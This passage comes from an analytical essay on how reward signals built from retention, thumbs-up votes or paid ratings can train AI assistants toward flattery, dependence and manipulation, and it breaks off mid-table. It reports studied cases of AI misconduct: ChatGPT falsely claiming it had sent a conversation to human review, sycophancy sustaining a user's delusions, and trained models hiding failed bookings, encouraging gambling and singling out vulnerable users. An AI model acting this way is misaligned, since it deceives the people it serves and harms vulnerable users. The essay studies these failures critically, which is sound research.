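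They also acknowledge the main technical obstacle, credit assignment. When the signal a developer cares about is sparse and noisy, training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. On recommender platforms, the signal from well-being is very faint. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change in 2018, it found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. Well-being is therefore very hard to train on, though these results don't prove that ranking has no effect on it.

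Return visits are much easier to measure than long-term benefit, as Kuaishou's tests showed, and raising the discount factor brought its simulated users back sooner. A developer who wants to reward long-term benefit will therefore be tempted to use retention, the long-term signal that responds within a few weeks. Avoiding this would require asking people later whether the assistant had helped them, including those who had stopped using it, since some of them left because it worked.

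## Whether rating one message at a time prevents the slide

Asking people months later whether an assistant helped them gives a developer one answer about hundreds of replies. Most assistants are instead trained on labels for single messages, which might itself protect users. Some patterns that hook users exist only across weeks. For example, a nightly check-in can become a ritual, and warmth that comes and goes can keep a user trying to win it back. If every label describes one message, no label describes these patterns, so it seems that training could never reinforce them.

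### What labels on single messages can teach

This argument is about granularity, which can be tested separately from the horizon by keeping the horizon long. Suppose a companion chatbot can be warm or distant on any given day, and each message carries a label for whether the user came back the next day. In this invented case, 90% of users return when today's tone differs from yesterday's, and 60% return when it is the same. A reward model given only today's message has no information about whether the tone changed. If the two tones are equally common, it scores both warm and distant messages at 0.75, so training doesn't favour alternating between them. A label on the whole week would show that more users return when the tone alternates.

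Rating one message at a time can keep a chatbot from learning to hook users, but only if the reward model's input is limited to that message. If the input also includes yesterday's conversation, the model will score a distant message after a warm day at 0.9 and a second warm message at 0.6. Training will then teach the chatbot to alternate between warmth and distance, even though each rating still applies to a single message.

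Other patterns hook users through repetition and need no coordination between messages, so rating single messages does not prevent them. The same model writes every reply, so a habit that slightly raises the rating of one message will appear in thousands. If compliments raise ratings, a user will get compliments every day for months, even though no one rated their effect over that time.

### Chai's experiments with a companion app

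Irvine and colleagues tested whether labels on single messages can change what users do weeks later. Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made its replies bland. The chatbot generated four replies to each message, a reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. They didn't train the chatbot itself on the reward. None of the reward models they tried received more than a few hundred words of the conversation.

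The main test used three reward models. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation after a reply, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and the third whether both would happen. Each was used with a separate group of new users for 30 days, and a fourth group used the chatbot without a reward model. The table shows the changes relative to the fourth group.

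| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

None of the three reward models was trained on retention, yet all three raised it, and the gains grew over the month. The model that predicted whether the user would ask for another reply raised retention twice as much as the one that predicted whether the user would continue, a difference well outside the margins of about 4.5 points. The first model's label records only the user's reaction to a single message, so rating one message at a time over a short horizon did not keep the reward from affecting return visits.

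Small effects on single messages can add up to a large one. Suppose users each get 60 bad replies in a month, and each reply has a 2% chance of making them give up on the app. About 30% of users will remain after the month. Removing 8% of the bad replies raises that share to about 33%, which is a tenth more users. But this can't be the whole explanation at Chai, because all three reward models cut requests for another reply by about the same amount. Perhaps some replies that prolong a conversation also make people less keen to come back, as the two-selves model would predict, but the experiment can't confirm that.

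It is also weak evidence that the app came to encourage compulsive use. People who seldom need a second draft may return because the chatbot has improved, and Irvine and colleagues did not ask users whether they regretted the time they spent. GPT-J was a weak model, so it produced many bad replies for the reward model to reject. A stronger model would make fewer plain mistakes to begin with, so rewarding it for continued conversation might favour something less useful than removing them.

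The app also asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. Reward models raised conversation length by 8.7% when they predicted at least two stars, 9.8% for at least three, and 1.2% for four, though the last figure is within its margin of error. These gains are much smaller than the 23.6% from predicting continuation, which might suggest that optimising for explicit ratings encourages engagement less than optimising for behaviour.

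The experiments don't support that conclusion. Chai ran them at different times with different users, and the results vary widely between tests. Predicting requests for another reply raised conversation length by 20.6% in one test and by 3.6% in the 30-day test. Irvine and colleagues don't report retention for the star ratings. Conversation length is a poor substitute because the label that lengthened conversations least in the 30-day test raised retention more than predicting continuation did.

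### Harm that no single reply contains

Suppose a woman in a new job asks an assistant to check an email to her manager and finds the check useful. Over the next few weeks she has it check messages to colleagues and then texts to her sister. By the third month she asks forty times a day and feels uneasy about sending anything unchecked. Every reply was accurate and polite, so a rater reading any one of them has no reason to mark it down.

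A good colleague would usually help, but would occasionally tell her that a message is fine and she can trust her own judgment. Suppose that raters who see only the latest request prefer a reply that just checks the message to that answer 70% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the answer that steps back scores lower by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training then makes that answer rarer everywhere, including on the fortieth request of the day. The problem is how often the assistant steps back, which a label on one reply can't record.

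Beliefs can build up in the same way. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates 100-round conversations with a user who weighs evidence perfectly but doesn't suspect the chatbot of sycophancy. The user starts 50% sure of a claim. The more sycophantic the chatbot is, the more often the user becomes convinced of something false. Very small nudges are enough to convince the user. If each reply multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.05, one reply moves the user from 50% to 51%, and a hundred replies move them to 99%.

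### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. He spent 300 hours talking with ChatGPT over about three weeks, some 14 hours a day, according to Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*. Brooks told Fortune (2026) that he repeatedly asked for a reality check and that ChatGPT kept assuring him his beliefs were real. He eventually stopped believing this with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

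Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts, which are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports some failures that anyone who knew the product could have spotted in a single message. For example, when Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT claimed to have sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it could not do.

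Adler also ran the transcripts through automatic classifiers that OpenAI had released as part of its research with MIT. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement and more than 90% for affirming that Brooks was unique (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*).

These flags apply to single messages, so the harm was partly visible one message at a time. But telling someone that an idea is original is often harmless and sometimes true. The stronger warning was that the classifiers flagged more than nine in ten messages for weeks, a pattern visible only by counting flags across many messages. Even that rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same classifiers flag ordinary conversations. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team about a month of psychological harm, one reply encouraged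 him to give problematic responses a thumbs-down. He would have been rating one message at a time, and for most of that month he had believed what he was reading.

Brooks is one person, and his case became known because it went badly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages at the same stage. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it lasted more than 50% longer.

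This correlation may arise because people who are already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to turn it romantic. But if a reward model learns from conversations like these to predict whether the user will continue, it will tend to score romantic messages higher, whether or not they cause anyone to stay.

### How replies change in long conversations

Most tests of sycophancy have used single replies or short exchanges, so *SPINE* (2026) extends testing to as many as 25 turns. *FIGS* (2026) shows how much a one-reply test can miss. In its conversations of five user turns, only 6% of sycophantic failures and 1% of the most severe ones occur in the first reply, compared with 20% if they were spread evenly. However, the simulated users apply more pressure and disclose more as they go on, so the later replies also respond to harder messages.

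Replaying the same user message with more or less history avoids this problem. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, gave newer models the transcript up to a certain message, and had another model judge the next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with a short history and 41.1% of the time with 350 more of the earlier messages.

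Longer histories contain more bad replies to imitate, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. When the researchers controlled for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, an extra 100 messages still raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and relationship-building by about 6, and made replies about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy. The earlier replies came mostly from the older GPT-4o, so conversations with some of the newer models might never have reached that point.

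In this test the judge scored one reply at a time with the earlier messages in view, and it found the failures. Labels on single messages can therefore capture a decline over hundreds of messages if the training prompts are that long and the rater reads them. Conversations in early preference data, such as Anthropic's crowdworker study, were short, so their ratings gave little information about how a model should answer its three-hundredth message.

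Even a rater who has the history cannot see some failures. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated man who gradually moves from odd experiences into psychosis. Human evaluators noted when each model began to describe his state in clinical terms and when it advised him to limit or stop using the chatbot.

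| Model | First clinical description | First advice to step away | Days with that advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 7 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

GPT-5.1 Instant identified a problem within a week and kept offering comfort and explanation, but in 30 days it never suggested that the man take a break from talking to it. A rater might reasonably approve of each reply, because a supportive reply isn't bad just for leaving out this advice. But leaving it out every time is a failure, and may be the most important one for someone who can't stop talking to a chatbot.

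Rewarding the advice wherever it appears would cause a different problem. Sterna and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5's reaction as premature medicalization, because the model began treating the man as ill and sending him away on day 3. Their test used one conversation per model and a script that stayed the same whatever the models replied, so it shows that these patterns occur but not how common they are.

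### What a larger unit would add and cost

A rating of a whole month could reflect the woman's growing unease about her emails or the lack of any suggestion to take a break, but there would be far fewer such ratings. Someone who sends 20 messages a day receives up to 600 replies that can be labelled in a month, but can give only one rating for the month itself. Chai's reward models learned from as many as 24 million labelled replies. Measuring the effect on retention took 30 days and groups of at least 10,000 new users, and produced one figure per group.

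Larger units are also noisier. On the day for which Chai published figures, half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer, while one in a thousand had more than 5,000. In a typical thousand conversations, the longest therefore has more messages than the shortest 500 combined. A few such conversations can dominate an average, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This made their results more stable but excluded the conversations most likely to resemble Brooks's.

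Rating a whole month also makes credit harder to assign. If the woman rates her month poorly, that doesn't show which of hundreds of replies should have been different. The same problem occurs in recommender systems with delayed rewards. Rating smaller units reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since Meta found that even thumbs-up votes on single messages cluster at friendly endings.

Users also won't necessarily give a harmful pattern a bad rating. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with the potential to disempower people, such as those where Claude scripted personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Users gave higher ratings to interactions with more of this potential. The woman with the emails might give her assistant the highest rating for the month.

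A paid rater outside the conversation could judge the pattern, but reading the Brooks transcripts at 250 words a minute would take about 67 hours. The easiest label to collect for a month of use is whether the person is still using the system at the end, so rating larger units can end up rewarding return visits, just as using longer horizons can.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by still labelling one message at a time but showing the grader more of the conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a version of this, in which a model reads the whole preceding dialogue and checks each new message for signs of a one-sided emotional bond. Classifiers like the ones Adler used could also count how often a behaviour has already occurred, so that the grader penalises each reply for its own contribution, and a tenth compliment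 more than the first. Such a grader would still miss a habit spread over separate conversations unless it could read those too.

A grader asked whether a reply feeds a habit the user would regret could mark down alternation between warmth and distance. Rewarding replies for predicted next-day return would reinforce that pattern.

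## Whether it matters who gives the rating

The woman who has an assistant check every email would probably give each check a thumbs-up, because each one calms her for a while. A stranger paid to compare the same replies wouldn't feel that relief. If a hook earns reward because of how it makes the user feel, having someone else rate the replies might remove that reward.

### What each rater knows and feels

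| | The user | A paid rater |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Their own situation and aims, and later how the advice worked out | The conversation on the screen, the instructions, and any facts there is time to check |
| Wants | Help, and often comfort or agreement | To follow the instructions and get through the work |
| Can come to feel | Flattered, attached or dependent | Persuaded or charmed by a reply, but not attached to the assistant |
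| What the model can learn about them | A lot, from their messages and any stored profile | Usually nothing |

Users who talk to an assistant repeatedly can come to depend on its reassurance, and that dependence can inflate their ratings. Paid raters typically read excerpts from different strangers' conversations, so they never come to need the assistant's reassurance and their ratings aren't inflated in this way.

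But a detached rater may still prefer the reply that makes the user dependent. Telling a user that someone who hasn't replied is "probably just busy" sounds kind to any reader, and the rater doesn't know that the user asked the same question last night. When the user describes a family quarrel, the rater hears only the user's side. A detached rater will also reward something that keeps users coming back if strangers enjoy it too. A private joke that delights the user may mean nothing to the rater, but praise and reassurance appeal to almost everyone.

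The last row of the table comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). They point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When users give the ratings, it can learn which tricks work on which people. Paid raters lose their anonymity if they hold the conversation themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, because their messages reveal something about them.

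### Advice that takes the user's side

Advice about personal quarrels is a good test of what users reward, because the advice they like most is often not the most useful. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such advice with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster behaved badly. The voters had blamed the poster in all four. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the poster's conduct or agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that the researchers had set either to endorse users' actions or to question them. The table shows the estimated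 effects of endorsement in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

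In relative terms, endorsement raised quality ratings by 9–15%, trust in the model by 6–9%, and willingness to return by about 13%. It lowered willingness to repair the relationship by 10–28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

Rewards based on users' ratings and on retention would both reinforce the endorsement, so switching between them would not help here. However, the experiments measured how willing people were to return and did not track whether they did. They also had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking criticism. A reply that helped people see the other side without passing judgment might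 have scored as well as the endorsement.

The experiments also give some evidence on whether the rater's position matters. The Reddit voters, who had no stake in the disputes, blamed the poster. Participants who imagined being the poster preferred the reply that contradicted those voters, and their preference was at least as strong as the preference for flattery among people discussing their own conflicts. Imagining oneself as the user may therefore be enough to make a rater prefer flattery, which is worrying because developers often ask paid raters to do this. The comparison is loose, though, because the voters judged the poster's behaviour rather than an assistant's reply, and the own-conflict experiment used a long chat while the other two used a single reply.

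Users may also mistake flattery for an impartial opinion, in which case they can't mark it down. Participants often described the endorsing model as "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, those who thought their adviser more objective were also more influenced by it.

### What thumbs-up votes favour

Most people in these experiments were imagining a dispute, and none of them had chosen to consult the assistant. Sharma and colleagues looked at votes from people who had chosen to consult Claude. Their study uses the idea of situational disempowerment, in which a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS is not disempowered.

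A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using a model to grade each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

- **Reality distortion.** At the severe level, the assistant confirms a delusion or invents information.
- **Value judgment distortion.** At the severe level, the user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant.
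- **Action distortion.** At the severe level, the user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life.

In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three, at 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. The other two still occurred in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases were concentrated in personal topics. They made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software development.

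Some conversations the researchers classed as showing reliance come close to compulsive use. In one group, people consulted Claude before almost every action, worried about reaching their message limits, and kept coming back after saying they meant to act independently. Because the study examined each conversation on its own, it can't show how long such habits lasted or how they began.

The finding that users rate potentially disempowering conversations more highly comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users voted on between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations at the moderate or severe level had an above-average share of thumbs-up votes, and the pattern was consistent across topics.

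Ratings were lower when users recognised the harm. The researchers separately identified conversations with signs that a distortion had actually taken place. The share of thumbs-up votes was still above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted or made a judgment against their own values. In the latter conversations, the signs often included regret. For example, some users sent romantic messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition.

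Users penalise some harm when they vote, but only harm they have already noticed. Someone who has adopted a conspiracy theory, for example, does not feel deceived. The evidence is also only a correlation. Each vote applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask for a verdict on their partner may also be easier to please than people who ask for working code, although the pattern is consistent across topics, which makes this explanation less likely.

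### What happens when a model trains on users' votes

Williams and colleagues trained models on votes from simulated users, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with a second language model, which played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up votes and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the model with KTO, the method for learning from single votes, and repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

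| Setting | Turns | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Supporting a harmful wish, such as drinking or gambling | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | 2 | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | Good experiences after the user went ahead | To leave out the dangers and so make the action more likely |
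| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree strongly even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. No conversation lasted more than two turns, so a short horizon did not prevent the behaviour.

In these tests every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit. That is plausible for the failed bookings, since customers cannot see an error that the assistant hides, but most people who want to stop gambling would not give a therapist a high rating for encouraging them to gamble. The researchers repeated the therapy test with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded sound advice and a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, which described members of the minority as gullible or overly dependent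 on the chatbot. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everybody else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why so small a group is enough. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by a with vulnerable users and lowers it by b with the rest, and that vulnerable users are a share s of the population. A model that treats everyone alike gains from the harmful reply only if

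s·a > (1 − s)·b

With s at 2%, a would have to be more than 49 times b. But if the model can tell the groups apart, it can give the harmful reply only to vulnerable users, which increases its reward whenever a is above zero, however small the group. The majority's good judgment then doesn't protect the minority, because the majority never receives the harmful reply.

The model learned to target vulnerable users even when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible. In one variation, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others, and the model learned to target the users who liked red. In another, both groups started with identical messages, and the model had to infer from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It made many mistakes, but it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those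 with others.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to stop the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to have another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often reduced the harm, though more in some settings than in others. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to divert users from booking at all, which is much harder for the second model to fault. For instance, it asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

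The simulation limits how far this applies to real people. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice, so the experiment can't measure how many real users vote that way. In the risky-action setting, going ahead always turned out well for the user, and in the booking setting the tool always failed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these features are unrealistic and say they wanted to find out whether such behaviour could emerge, not how often it does. They did not test real users, partly because training a model to manipulate people would raise ethical problems.

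Other work makes parts of the result more believable. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from real evaluators taught models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which added a reward based on users' votes, is an example from a real product. More recent models also adjust to the person they are talking to. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message. The models then agreed more often when they should have objected, by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini), while a profile of a different person made little difference. This shows that models can use the kind of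 information that targeting requires, though not that training on votes caused the adjustment.

### Whether paid raters do better

Replacing users' votes with paid ratings would remove most of the reward for targeting individuals, but not the reward for flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made between pairs of replies. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. Each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs had one of the largest effects, although the workers also favoured truthful replies.

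Those crowdworkers were rating conversations they had held themselves, so they were partly in the user's position. A second experiment in the same study used more detached raters. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the researchers produced one reply that corrected the user and another that agreed as convincingly as possible. Crowdworkers who had not stated the misconception themselves chose between the two without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was demanding because the agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. These raters had no wish to hear that they were right, but they could still reward a falsehood because they didn't know the facts.

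Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three sets of preference data. The first was the Anthropic crowdworkers' comparisons. The second came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between replies from different models. The third, Community Alignment, came from annotators in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. A model graded how agreeable each reply was, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them.

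| Who chose | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap between more and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, the crowdworkers and the Arena visitors both chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, and the annotators in five countries did so about 52% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to an extra reward for agreeable replies of about 0.35 in the first two groups and 0.10 in the third. This overstates the reward for flattery, because users are often right, and then agreeing with them is the better answer. The figures still suggest that paying raters changes little if the raters are told to judge as though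 they were the user.

The groups differed more when agreement was likely to do harm. When a user made an unjustified claim about morality or a relationship, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points among Arena visitors and 3.4 points among crowdworkers. The annotators in five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, with a gap of −2.3 points. Between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Arena visitors but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points among crowdworkers. Perhaps this is because people want agreement most when they have something to defend, and workers playing a part have less at stake.

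This is the best available evidence that the rater's identity matters, but it doesn't isolate identity, because the three groups also saw different conversations and received different instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrast to all of these together. A cleaner experiment would show the same replies, with the same question, to the people who had asked for the advice and to strangers.

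The study of Claude conversations also tested a preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the best from samples of different sizes. If it favoured disempowering replies, their share among its picks would have risen as the samples grew, but it stayed roughly the same.

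The preference model did not favor disempowering replies as users' votes did. On these prompts, the extra reward for a disempowering reply was close to zero on average, so the reward would have done little to encourage or discourage such replies in training. A chooser that always avoided them could have selected far fewer of them from the same 32 replies. However, the prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the replies was inconsistent, which may have hidden a small preference in either direction. The preference model also used a different rating standard from the voters, so the result can't be attributed to the change of rater alone.

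### Whether users know their own interests best

The woman with the emails might reasonably object if a stranger marked down a reply for making her too reliant on an assistant. She knows how much a bad email could hurt her at work, and may have decided that an extra check is worthwhile. An outside rater knows none of this and may simply dislike the way she works.

Users know better than any outsider what they were trying to achieve, whether an explanation was at the right level and, later, whether the advice worked. The fall in thumbs-up votes after regretted actions suggests that their ratings can reflect this knowledge. They are less reliable judges of things they can't observe, such as whether the booking went through or how a quarrel looks to the other person. They are even less reliable when the reply has changed the belief they use to judge it.

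Outside raters also bring their own values. Cheng and colleagues used the verdicts of one Reddit community as their main standard for who was in the wrong, and they warn that these verdicts may reflect the norms and biases of a particular population. They found similar results with other baselines, but those baselines would not settle a dispute between people from different cultures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had their grader put claims based on faith or values in a separate category instead of calling them true or false, but an annotator under time pressure may be less careful to make that distinction.

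In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues argue that each person must discover their own values. An assistant that replaces a user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions. They add that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. If they are right, a rater who rewards an assistant for telling people how to live could do the same kind of damage as one who rewards it for flattering them.

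However, raters can judge a reply without deciding what is good for the user. A developer can ask them whether the reply is accurate, whether it ignores the other person in a quarrel, or whether it gives a verdict where it could have helped the user reach their own. But on whether a habit is worth keeping, the user's considered opinion should count for more than a stranger's, preferably an opinion given when the user isn't anxious about an email.

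The choice of question can also matter when the rater stays the same. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgments. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies, with and without an explicit user request for truthful answers placed before each conversation. The replies it chose with the request were consistently less sycophantic.

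Having someone other than the user rate replies therefore gives partial protection. It keeps the user's growing dependence out of the ratings and makes it harder for a model to earn reward by exploiting one person's weaknesses. But the model can still earn reward for a hook that strangers also like, unless raters are instructed to mark it down. Meta's paid annotators, for example, have no reason to mark it down when their task is to pick the more engaging reply. If they instead had to judge whether a reply helped the woman trust her own writing, they could mark down another unnecessary check, provided they could see that it was her fortieth that day.

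## Grading responses against written principles

In principle-based grading, developers write down a standard, such as "mark down unnecessary checks", and a model can then apply it to millions of replies. Developers now rely heavily on this method. Shortening the time horizon or asking a stranger to vote still rewards hooks that almost everybody likes. A written rule can penalize those hooks instead, provided the grader notices them and the rule carries enough weight.

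### From a rule to a reward

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced crowdworkers' judgments about harmful replies with a model's judgments, based on a list of sixteen principles. The researchers first had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers to provocative prompts, using one principle at a time, and trained it to imitate the rewrites. The reward came from a second stage:

1. The model writes two replies to a prompt.
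2. A grading model reads the prompt, both replies and one principle, then answers a multiple-choice question about which reply fits the principle better.
3. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label for that pair.
4. A reward model learns to predict these labels, and its scores guide reinforcement learning in the usual way.

If the grader gives reply A a probability of 80%, the reward model learns to score A higher than the other reply by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. In the method that made written principles famous, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, and the reward model learned from both their labels and the grader's.

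OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) skips the second reward model. It breaks a policy into short statements that a grader can judge true or false, for example that the reply contains an apology or that it lectures the user. If φᵢ is the grader's probability that statement i is true, the reward is

R = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where r is the score from an ordinary reward model and the weights w come from fitting the formula to a small set of ranked examples. When the policy changes, developers rewrite the statements and refit the weights, which is much quicker than collecting new votes.

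In the same year, *Deliberative Alignment* taught reasoning models the text of OpenAI's safety policies so they could think about the relevant rule before answering. During reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the policy scored the answers. The judge did not see the reasoning behind them, because the researchers worried that rewarding the reasoning would teach the model being trained to disguise it.

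More recent work often uses rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a grader checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the reply meets. This extends reinforcement learning to qualities no program can check, such as whether medical advice covers the right warning signs.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes the clearest case of a rule against pleasing the user becoming a reward. OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used that score as a reward signal. Anthropic uses its constitution less directly, by having Claude generate example replies and rank possible replies based on it.

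### What the published rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec has discouraged flattery since at least February 2025. The Decoder quotes that version as asking for "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a section called "No other objectives" commits the company to user benefit and rules out pursuing revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. With teenagers, it should also avoid romantic roleplay and never present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

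In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or optimise for engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is. People return to such a person because they benefit from it, not out of compulsion. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code they don't want to learn to write. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

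These rules come close to distinguishing satisfaction from compulsive use, much closer than a retention reward does. But some are far easier to grade than others. A grader can see in one reply whether the assistant claimed to understand the user better than their friends do, but not whether the user would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the assistant, or whether an hour on the site was beneficial.

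### Two replies to a lonely user

Suppose a user writes late one evening that nobody else listens to them and asks the assistant to stay. In reply A, the assistant promises not to leave, says nobody understands the user the way it does, and adds that it is longing to tell them something tomorrow. In reply B, the assistant offers to keep talking tonight, is open about being an AI, and asks about a sister the user mentioned earlier.

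With invented but plausible numbers, an approval rating favours A. If raters choose it 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it an extra reward of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A retention reward favours A as well, if 80% of users come back the next day after A and 65% after B. A rubric based on the published rules might score the replies like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
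|---|---|---|---|
| Responds warmly to the loneliness | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Is honest about what the assistant is | +2 | No | Yes |
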